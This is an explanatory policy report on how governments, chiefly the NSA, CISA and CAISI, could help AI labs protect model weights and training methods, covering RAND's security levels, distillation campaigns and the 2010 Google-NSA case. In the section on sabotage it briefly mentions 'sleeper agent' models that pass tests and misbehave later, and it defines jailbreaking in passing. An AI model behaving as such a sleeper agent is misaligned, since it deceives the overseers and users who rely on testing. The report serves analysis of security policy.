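# Government Help in Securing AI Labs: Red-Teaming, Clearances and Partnerships Modeled on Critical Infrastructure

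## What AI labs must protect and what governments can offer them

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Like other technology companies, they employ security staff and buy commercial security products. But their models also interest foreign intelligence services, which have more money and patience than criminal gangs, and some of the defenses against these services require knowledge, people and powers that only a government has. The United States and several European countries already give this kind of help to banks, power companies and arms makers. Whether to extend it to AI labs is now a policy question, especially in the United States, where most of the leading labs are.

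Three US agencies matter most for securing AI labs. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's classified systems. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, works with industry on securing AI. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency, helps federal agencies and infrastructure operators defend themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models by agreement with their makers.

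### What a thief or saboteur would want

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, attributes their appeal largely to cost. Training reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million for GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A thief pays only to run the model. The strongest models now require billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), and a stolen copy runs without the safeguards that the developer puts around its commercial service.

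Because the weights fill terabytes, limiting how fast data can leave the storage system makes copying them slow and easier to notice. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take 23 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be very useful and cause almost no inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

Training methods are harder to guard. A method may be simple enough to explain in one conversation. It exists in code, chat messages and researchers' memories, and an employee can reveal it at a conference without meaning to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer using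 year-old methods would need nearly three times as many chips for the same result.

A lab's unreleased work is also a target. In December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that models still in testing are more valuable targets than those on sale, because they are more advanced and some of them help to build their successors.

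AI labs must guard against sabotage as well as theft. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that look harmless in tests and misbehave later, and a contributor to The Cipher Brief fears that China could plant such behavior in systems meant for American infrastructure or defense. Data centers are also vulnerable. According to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, the consultancy Gladstone AI described in April 2025 an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

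### How distillation differs from theft

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers use it to transfer the abilities of their own large models to smaller, cheaper ones. An outsider can also distill a competitor's commercial model by sending it millions of questions and training on the replies, without entering the competitor's network or obtaining the weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes this practice.

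A distilled copy of a model is usually worse than the original. The White House acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The head of an industry body for AI developers told Congress in June 2026 that distilled copies also lack the original's safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). By contrast, someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself.

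Direct theft and distillation require largely different defenses. A lab guards against theft by isolating its storage and monitoring its staff, but to detect distillation it has to monitor its customers, looking for accounts that run day and night or groups of accounts that act in concert. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), US agencies have suggested that labs quietly switch suspected accounts to a weaker model or vary the answers to make them less useful as training data. Government break-in tests of a lab's network would not help against distillation, but a government could help a good deal if it knows which firms are behind which accounts.

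### Recent attempts

The best documented campaigns of 2025 and 2026 are cases of distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw 16 million exchanges from its Claude model, Defense One (2026) reported. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so any single account might not look alarming. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models with new, better hidden methods.

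In a memo to federal agencies on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. He wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. Kratsios named no companies, but in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued an advisory that listed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government likely knew.

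China rejects all of this as an attack on its industry. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* also quotes the US Treasury secretary, who threatened sanctions for distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft. The companies making the accusation compete with those they accuse, but the detail in the advisory, including which abilities each firm sought, makes it hard to dismiss the campaigns as ordinary heavy use.

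Less is publicly known about break-ins. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its systems. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. Nobody took model weights. Officials and data-center operators also told Gladstone's researchers about an attack in which intellectual property was stolen from a top US company's AI data center, but the researchers named neither the company nor the thief.

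No public evidence shows that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading American model. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US") pointed out that the Financial Times's December 2026 article on the labs' weaknesses offered no sign that Chinese hackers had taken OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. But a theft could have stayed secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

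### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND's 2024 report also supplied the scale people now use to compare labs. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then estimated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each class to use against an average tech company. A defense generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 AI company employees and six government information security specialists.

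| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An insider-threat program, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of security |
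| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on data leaving it, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 is meant to withstand the kind of operation that a leading cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that such a state gives top priority. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would likely require help from the national security community.

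RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL3 rating is therefore a fairly reliable guide to how well a lab can resist criminals, but a much less reliable guide to how well it can resist spies.

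The leading labs have roughly that rating in late 2026. The Financial Times reported on December 4 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm the report, according to its story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, but other evidence supports it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had conceded in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and added that no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI says that it protects its models with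 multiple layers of security. The public evidence for Google DeepMind is older. The company claimed SL2, and the essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that claim entirely credible.

The contractor episode at Anthropic fits the lower end of that range. SL3 should stop contractors who misuse their position, although these contractors gained only the use of a model, not access to its weights.

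### Do labs spend too little on security?

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives two reasons why the market will not close the gap (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The first is that a lab bears only part of the harm from a breach. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $300 million measure would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. On average, the measure would save society as a whole $1 billion but the lab only $100 million, so a lab that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

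Competition is the other reason. Tight security slows research because people wait for permissions and work on isolated machines, and a lab that accepts this delay alone falls behind its rivals. Even a lab that would gladly accept the delay if its rivals did too may therefore not tighten its security.

Nevo grants that labs have strong incentives to guard their property. Weights are the product of a lab's largest investments, and a rival who steals them can undercut it. Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 supports this point. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company set up restricted computing clusters, fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, and put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. No law compelled it to do so. But the remarks of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are broadly consistent with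 Nevo's second problem. He called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart, and he asked for legislation that would bind every developer.

The reply works better for some threats than for others. A lab loses sales at once if a competitor steals its model and sells it cheaply, but it may not lose any customers if an intelligence service steals the model and uses it to break into power stations. Nevo gives the example of a backdoor that an adversary plants for use in wartime, which doesn't affect the company's peacetime profits. Labs therefore have the least incentive to invest in security where the public danger is greatest, and on balance the case that they underinvest in defending against states looks strong.

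It is less clear that government help is the remedy. A lab that could spend more on security but chooses not to might need a rule, and free government services could even let it spend less. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said of the labs that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four approaches and expected the least security from voluntary collaboration with government and the most from binding standards. They also warned that strict requirements could hamper innovation, shut out small firms and hurt American competitiveness. The argument for government help therefore has to rest on things that a lab could not buy at any price.

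### What only a government has

Classified intelligence is the clearest example of what governments can offer AI labs. A security company sees the attacks its customers discover, while an intelligence agency can watch the attacker and may learn which lab a foreign service plans to target, and how, before the attack happens. Many state operations never become public, so a lab that plans from published incidents will underestimate its opponent. Rosen recommended that labs get access to classified threat assessments.

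Governments also know how such attacks work because they carry them out. US spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports that RAND cites. A lab can hire people who used to do this work, but it cannot get the agencies' current tools, which include stocks of software flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered. Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce advanced state techniques and wants government teams to attack the labs' systems instead, with permission.

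Governments can also help with background checks. An employer can call references and search court files, but a government investigator can also consult intelligence and law-enforcement records, and may find a foreign contact that the applicant left out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list personnel vetting to a government standard among the methods for their two highest levels of protection for training know-how. Employment law limits how closely a private company may screen its staff, and Nevo thinks that AI labs may need exceptions like those that already exist in the nuclear industry.

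Finally, governments can offer counterintelligence, the work of catching spies. A company that discovers a spy can dismiss him, but the state can put him under surveillance, arrest him or expel his handler, and it can impose sanctions on the firm that receives the stolen goods. These actions rest on legal powers that a government cannot transfer to a company by contract.

None of these assets guarantees success. RAND's list of organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several US intelligence agencies. According to the same report, the requirements and resources the United States gives its critical infrastructure do not reliably keep foreign states out, so the same model may not keep them out of AI labs. Government help can make attacks harder and more likely to be discovered, but that is less protection than SL5 promises.

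### Two meanings of red-teaming

"Red-teaming" has two meanings in this field. In the older sense, a red team attacks an organization's networks, buildings or staff as a real adversary would, with its leaders' permission but usually without its defenders' knowledge. RAND's SL3 includes this kind of testing by elite outsiders who have a substantial budget and access to the system's design and code, and who also test what a rogue employee could do. The team looks for weaknesses in the lab's own security, such as a guard who lets a stranger in or a password that gives access to too many systems.

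In the newer sense of "red-teaming," the tester attacks the model. Specialists try to coax it into giving dangerous help, or measure how well it can break into computers. Model testing is a clearer name for this. Meserole's testimony to Congress uses "red-teaming" in both senses, listing it once as a security control, alongside access controls and monitoring, and again as a method for evaluating what models can do.

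Testing a model and testing a lab's network require different people and different access. Model testers can often work through the same interface as customers and may learn nothing about the network, while network testers don't need to use the model at all. CAISI's agreements with the labs cover model testing, so a good result there is no evidence that the weights are safe. Each kind of test can still inform the other. Several labs' safety policies base a model's protection on its capabilities, so when testers find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the lab has to defend it against more capable attackers.

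## Google's request to the NSA after the 2009 intrusion

In early 2010 Google reportedly asked the NSA to help it investigate a break-in that it had traced to China. The government has never confirmed the arrangement, so the public account comes from press reports, a court case and unnamed officials. An AI lab that discovered that a foreign state had broken into its network would be in much the same position, because it too would be a commercial company with valuable secrets and no established right to an intelligence agency's help.

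### The intrusion and the reported agreement

Google detected the attack in mid-December 2009 and announced it on January 12, 2010. The attackers stole intellectual property from Google and also targeted at least twenty other large companies, according to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010). Google thought a main goal was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers apparently reached only two accounts and saw subject lines and account details, but no messages. Google said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant leaving China.

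*Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014), a book excerpt that relies largely on unnamed officials, gives a fuller account. The thieves got into the system that let users sign in to many Google services with one password. Engineers counted its code among the company's "crown jewels". Google traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan and, a former senior intelligence official told Harris, broke into it. There it found evidence of intrusions at nearly three dozen other companies. *Google to Partner with NSA for Cyber-Security* (Prince, 2010) reported that China denied any involvement and that security researchers disagreed about how much the technical clues proved.

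Google seems to have known more about the attack than the NSA. According to a person familiar with the investigation cited in Fox News' *NSA Helping Google Investigate Cyber Attacks*, NSA officials had heard only rumors of it before the public announcement. Harris writes that Google alerted the NSA and the FBI. On either account, the NSA's surveillance of foreign hackers had not produced a warning for Google.

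The Wall Street Journal reported that the NSA's general counsel drafted an agreement within 24 hours of Google's announcement, according to a case history by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit group. Other newspapers described the terms on February 4, while the two sides were still negotiating. The NSA would look for weaknesses in Google's hardware and software, judge the attackers' sophistication and help explain how they got in. Google would share the types of malicious code it had found but no related proprietary data, according to AFP's *Google, US intel teaming up to fight cyberattacks* (2010). The NSA would not see users' searches or e-mail, according to Prince.

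The officials who spoke to Harris described a broader trade, in which Google gave the NSA information about traffic on its networks and received intelligence about foreign hackers. Harris also infers that the two sides built a tool for detecting intrusions, but this is little more than a guess based on the type of agreement and an NSA spokeswoman's general remark about "tailored solutions". Google also received information it could not have bought from a security company. Harris reports that Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, was given a temporary security clearance to attend a classified briefing on the attack, which government analysts had attributed to a unit of the Chinese army.

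### The lawsuit over the records

On the day newspapers described the agreement, EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the NSA's records of any collaboration with Google. The NSA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, which lawyers call a Glomar response. EPIC sued in September 2010, lost in 2011 and lost again on appeal in May 2012.

The appeals court relied on a 1959 law under which the NSA need not disclose its functions or activities. The government runs largely on commercial technology, so the NSA checks the products the government buys for weaknesses. Brown (2012), writing for the court in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, reasoned that confirming or denying contact with Google might reveal whether the NSA considered the attack a threat to government systems. It made no difference which side had made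 contact first. The press reports did not matter either, because only the NSA could waive its secrecy.

Brown also gave the practical reason that companies might hesitate to approach the NSA if anyone could find out by filing a request. An AI lab that had just been breached would probably have the same concern. But the ruling means that outsiders cannot check whether the NSA's help improved Google's security, or whether the agency accessed users' e-mail.

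### What the NSA may do on a private network

The NSA's defensive authority centers on national security systems, which agencies and their contractors use for intelligence, codes, military command, weapons or classified information. A 1990 presidential directive governed this work until June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) replaced it. In an emergency, the NSA's director may now direct the head of an agency to protect such a system, even one that a company operates for the agency. The NSA may also give technical help to the system's owner or operator on request. If an AI lab runs a classified system for the Pentagon, these powers cover that system but not the lab's training clusters or office network.

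NSA (2022) policy describes the agency's cybersecurity mission as covering national security systems, the Defense Department and defense contractors, for whom it runs standing services. Its legal authority to help other companies is much more limited. Greer (2010), then an NSA lawyer, wrote in *Square Legal Pegs in Round Cyber Holes* that the agency had no express authority to give private companies direct operational help. Even if it saw a massive foreign attack on American banks, it could help them only through the Department of Homeland Security or another agency responsible for the sector. That agency had to make an explicit request and supervise the work, and the NSA could do only what the request covered. Greer called the paperwork "awkward and time consuming". CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security, can now help companies directly if they ask.

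The company's consent also matters legally, because the Federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting communications, with exceptions when a party to the communication has agreed or when a service provider needs to protect its own property. According to Greer, the NSA therefore needs a formal request from a network's owner or service provider before it can monitor the network for defensive purposes. The owner may also have to show that its users consented to monitoring.

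Another legal route is a cooperative research and development agreement, the kind the NSA reportedly drafted for Google. A 1986 law lets the government work with a company on a specific project that helps bring government technology to market, according to ABA Journal's *Google Seeks Help from Spy Agency on Hack Attacks, Raising Privacy Concerns*. The company receives no payment, but it can use government staff and facilities and gets exclusive patent rights to whatever they design. The government can use any information the project generates. Studying one intrusion to build a better detector could plausibly count as research, but guarding a company's network year after year would be much harder to describe that way.

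### When a company acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government and by anyone acting on its behalf. This normally doesn't apply to a company that searches its own systems for its own reasons. But if the government prompted the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent. The search then has to meet constitutional standards, and if it doesn't, prosecutors may be unable to use what the company found.

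Official encouragement can be enough to bring a private company's search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that allowed but did not require railroads to test workers for drugs. It held that the Fourth Amendment still applied, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and sought access to the results.

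For AI labs, the problem is most likely to arise over distillation. A lab that looks for suspicious accounts to protect its business is in a fairly safe legal position, especially if its terms of service warn customers about monitoring. Its position is weaker if an agency names the accounts and asks for their conversations. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad, but distillers use proxy accounts to hide their identities, so the lab may have to read the conversations before it knows whose they are.

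### The 2013 disclosures

Google and the NSA stayed in contact after 2010. ZNetwork's *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* quotes a message in which Keith Alexander, the agency's director, invited Google's Eric Schmidt to a meeting on mobile device security. Alexander wrote that a group made up mainly of Google, Apple and Microsoft had agreed on core security principles.

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had meanwhile been collecting data from Google without its knowledge. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described a program called MUSCULAR, in which the NSA and its British counterpart tapped the private cables that linked Google's data centers to one another, and did the same to Yahoo. Google encrypted traffic between its users and its servers but left much of the traffic between its data centers unencrypted. According to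 one document, the NSA had collected more than 181 million new records in 30 days. The tapping took place outside the United States, where the agency operates under looser rules. The NSA said it pursued only valid foreign targets and denied trying to get around American law.

Google had complied with government orders to hand over data under a program called Prism, but MUSCULAR involved no order and no notice. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, who had signed the 2010 announcement about China, said the company was outraged. Google sped up the encryption of its internal links. Microsoft's general counsel wrote that government snooping might now be an "advanced persistent threat", a term the industry used mostly for Chinese state hackers.

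Nothing public suggests that the NSA used what it learned in the 2010 arrangement to tap the cables, but the disclosures gave companies a reason to fear that it might do so in a similar case. Fox News had already reported in 2010 that the debate over domestic surveillance had made some companies reluctant to work with the NSA, for fear of losing their customers' trust. Cooperation did partly recover. In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

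### An agency that both exploits and repairs flaws

The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. Its training slides, *CNO Legal Authorities*, place such break-ins within its signals intelligence mission. Critics of the Google arrangement therefore objected that the NSA was the wrong agency for the job. Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, German (2010) argued in *Cybersecurity is Not Your Gig, NSA!* that the NSA is mainly a spy agency.

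The conflict is sharpest over software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered. Suppose the NSA finds one in a program that both an American company and a Chinese ministry use. If the NSA tells the maker, the company becomes safer, but the agency loses a way into the ministry. Harris, citing only unnamed experts and officials, reports that the NSA even paid some companies to leave flaws unfixed. The same excerpt also gives a contrary example from 2010, when the NSA told computer makers about a flaw that could permanently disable their machines, and they had it fixed.

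The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose security flaws it finds. An agency that finds a new flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which tells the other participating agencies. They have five working days to respond. If they disagree about disclosure, their experts confer, and then a board from about ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The board weighs the flaw's intelligence value against how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board reconsiders that decision every year.

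This gives defenders a say, but the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the process. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The best-known failure is EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA reportedly kept the tool for more than five years and warned Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. In May 2017, hackers whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted British hospitals.

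The objection somewhat weakens the case for government attack tests on AI labs. Nevo wants official teams to use methods that commercial testers lack, but each time a team uses a secret flaw against a lab, it risks revealing the flaw to the lab's defenders. The NSA may therefore hold back its best tools. It could still help without revealing them, for example by advising a lab to isolate a certain system without explaining why.

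### What carries over to an AI lab

An AI lab can make the same basic bargain with the NSA. It can ask for help, set limits in writing and deny the agency access to its customers' conversations, as Google reportedly did with searches and e-mail. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security also relies on consent. It calls for partnerships with "willing" companies, including joint research, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. A research agreement like the one drafted for Google would suit some of that work, such as designing hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a model runs.

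Google called the NSA after the theft, when it could still rewrite code and change how users signed in. A lab whose weights have been stolen can do nothing to the thief's copy, which keeps working. To protect weights, the lab and the government would therefore have to agree on terms before an attack and test the defenses in advance. Those tests would also give government staff more access to the lab's secrets than Google's agreement reportedly did, because a realistic test has to include the systems that hold the weights.

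Labs may also have more to fear from giving the government access to their networks. The government buys their models and sometimes restricts them, and in 2026 it was in an open dispute with Anthropic. A lab might therefore worry that what the NSA learns about its network will reach officials who are negotiating with it. Greer warned that sharing threat information directly with companies could violate prohibitions on preferential treatment. Helping only three or four leading labs would raise that problem and give their rivals grounds to complain, unless smaller developers could get help on similar terms.

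## The NSA's free security services for defense contractors

Companies that work for the Pentagon, including AI labs that sell to it, can now sign up for free security help from the NSA before they are attacked. Google reportedly had to negotiate with the agency after an attack. The NSA provides the help through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in 2020 in an unclassified space just outside the agency's fence, according to The Record's *NSA touts collaboration wins following year of massive hacks*.

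### Who qualifies and what a company signs

To qualify, a company needs either an active Pentagon contract or access to nonpublic Pentagon information, according to NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*. ("DIB" stands for defense industrial base, the official name for defense contractors.) Subcontractors qualify too. The company emails the center, whose staff check its eligibility, and then signs a short agreement. Commercial providers help it set up the services, sometimes in less than 30 minutes. It can take all four services or just one.

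The Pentagon's chief information officer pays for the program through competitively awarded contracts, ClearanceJobs reported, and the NSA adds its knowledge of foreign hackers. An enrolled company doesn't have to tell the center about break-ins, although its Pentagon contracts may require it to report them elsewhere.

The NSA already counts some AI companies as defense contractors. In August 2025 Bailey Bickley, who runs the program, gave examples of less obvious contractors, including AI companies whose models the Pentagon was adopting and foreign-owned water and gas companies that supply American bases overseas (BizTech, 2025).

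### How the four services work

One service, Protective DNS, filters web addresses. Before a computer connects to a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in a directory called the domain name system, or DNS. The NSA's service handles these lookups for the company, checks each name against lists of malicious sites from commercial vendors and the NSA's own intelligence, and blocks the connection if it finds a match. An employee who clicks a link to a listed site in a fraudulent email won't reach it, and malicious code already inside the network may fail to contact its controller. In return, the NSA receives the companies' lookup data and analyzes it to learn how foreign states target contractors.

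Another service, attack surface management, lists the company's systems that anyone can reach over the internet and uses commercial scanners to check them for flaws and misconfigurations. The company then gets a report that ranks the problems by severity and by whether attackers are already exploiting them, according to a summary from the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center (DC3, 2024).

The center also offers automated penetration testing, in which software from Horizon3.ai tries to break into a contractor's internal network. The software can act as an outsider or a malicious insider, and can start with or without a password. It combines small weaknesses, such as badly configured servers and exposed credentials, and shows which data an attacker could reach. After the contractor fixes a problem, the software repeats the attack to check the fix. This is much narrower than a red-team exercise. The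 contractor runs the test itself, so its defenders get no practice at noticing a hidden intruder, and the test doesn't include attempts to talk past the guards.

Finally, the NSA exchanges threat intelligence with companies that have their own security analysts. It opens a secure channel, sends them unpublished information about attackers, and answers their questions. According to ClearanceJobs, this is the main benefit for large contractors, while smaller ones gain more from the services that improve their basic security.

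### What the published results show

The program has grown quickly. The center filtered web addresses for 40 contractors in 2021, and more than 600 organizations had enrolled in its services by late 2023, according to SoS-VO's *NSA Blocked 10 Billion Connections to Malicious and Suspicious Domains*. The NSA's report for fiscal year 2024 put enrollment at 1,000 and the total number of defense contractors at more than 100,000. The head of Horizon3.ai estimated that total at about 300,000, so the program had reached at most 1% of contractors.

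In the first year, 200 contractors ran 20,000 hours of automated penetration tests, found 50,000 vulnerabilities and fixed about 70% of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025). At one research company, the software took five minutes to reach a store of more than three million files, some of them on nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. Horizon3.ai said its software typically needed 13 minutes to take over the system that controls a network's user accounts.

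The figures for blocked web addresses are harder to interpret because one infected computer can repeat the same lookup thousands of times, so the number of blocks can far exceed the number of attacks. The NSA has reported handling 70 million lookups a day and blocking billions of malicious ones in total. For a group of more than 20 companies that supply US forces in Europe, the agency's own information accounted for 3.2 million of the 3.4 million threats blocked.

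Individual cases are stronger evidence that the intelligence helps. In fiscal 2024 the NSA found that several companies that transport military cargo were running software with known flaws, and that attackers were trying to exploit the flaws. It alerted the companies, which installed fixes within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. The NSA chose which cases to publish, though, and almost all the other figures come from the agency or its suppliers. No public evaluation has compared break-ins at enrolled companies with those at similar companies outside the program, or measured how many state intrusions the services missed.

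### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on September 28, 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). An NSA study had just identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*. The center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security and became part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

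Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* reported that Nakasone wanted to make sure foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities". But the center's formal purpose was to promote the safe adoption of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors, which mostly means protecting the users of AI. Its first guidance, in April 2024, was for organizations that run AI systems that someone else built.

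That guidance lacks some of what a lab needs to protect its weights. Mitch and colleagues checked five sets of security standards and guidance, including the NSA's, for 126 measures that RAND recommends for SL2 to SL4. Several of the most important measures had no detailed standard in any of the five. These included monitoring how software interacts with the weights and having a team regularly try to steal the weights.

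The center turned to AI labs in 2024. Kristina Walter, who then led the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies". The NSA would tell the companies what it knew about states that were targeting or misusing AI, so they could disrupt the activity. Walter would not name the companies, but said her team chose them based on who would have the biggest impact on national security. Nakasone had by then retired and joined OpenAI's board, but Walter said her team had not dealt with him as a board member.

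She also insisted that the center's work with companies played no part in American offensive operations. Her assurance addresses the fear that the Snowden disclosures created, but outsiders cannot verify it. The results of the partnerships are not public either.

In 2026 the NSA renamed the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI, described in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work includes protecting models and training data from theft, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. Its added duties include building partnerships with AI companies, under the June 2026 presidential memorandum, and working with CAISI to evaluate models, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy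 AI on top-secret networks* reports that the unit is also the main source of technical expertise for a task force studying how to run commercial models on the most highly classified networks.

The AI Security Center's size is not public, so it is hard to judge whether it can do all this and also work closely with several labs. The NSA is also reorganizing. It plans five new organizations, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, and expects them to be fully running by mid-January 2027 (RedState, *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI*, 2026). The center could plausibly belong to either of those two. Nakasone thinks the overhaul is probably needed but warned that its success depends on execution and on a workforce under growing pressure from retirements (Otto, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*, 2026).

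### What an AI lab with a Pentagon contract would get

An AI lab with an active Pentagon contract could enroll today on the same terms as any other contractor. The table lists what each service would provide and how a capable state could get around it.

| Service | What the lab would gain | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Web address filtering | Blocks on sites the NSA or commercial vendors know to be malicious | Use a new address, or send stolen data through an ordinary cloud service |
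| Scanning from outside | A ranked list of flaws in systems exposed to the internet | Use a flaw that nobody else has discovered, or recruit an employee |
| Automated penetration testing | Evidence of what an intruder or a rogue employee could reach on the internal network | Use techniques the software lacks, or tamper with equipment before delivery |
| Threat intelligence exchange | Unpublished warnings, and NSA analysts who answer questions | Prepare the operation without the NSA noticing |

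The lab might not get the penetration tests. The NSA describes them as a service for small businesses, although it promised in its 2024 report to extend them to any interested contractor that qualifies. A leading lab can pay for similar software and for skilled human testers.

If the lab handles sensitive but unclassified Pentagon information, it could also join a separate program at the department's Cyber Crime Center, which offers threat reports, malware analysis and round-the-clock help with incidents (Collins, 2026, *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners*). That program had more than 1,200 industry partners in April 2026.

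These services would help somewhat against the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop. Bickley said that Chinese hackers still prefer to get in through known flaws that companies have left unpatched, because then they don't have to use expensive secret ones. A lab that closes the known flaws forces such attackers to spend more on each attempt. But leading state hacking groups can afford that, so SL4 also requires isolated storage for the weights and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. The NSA's services include neither, so they would help a lab meet SL3 more reliably but would not bring it to SL4.

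Most of the NSA's services would not help protect model weights at SL5, which calls for a completely isolated network with no web traffic to filter and no public-facing systems to scan. The staff's ordinary computers would still need protection, because an intruder there could read about training methods or learn who has access to the isolated network.

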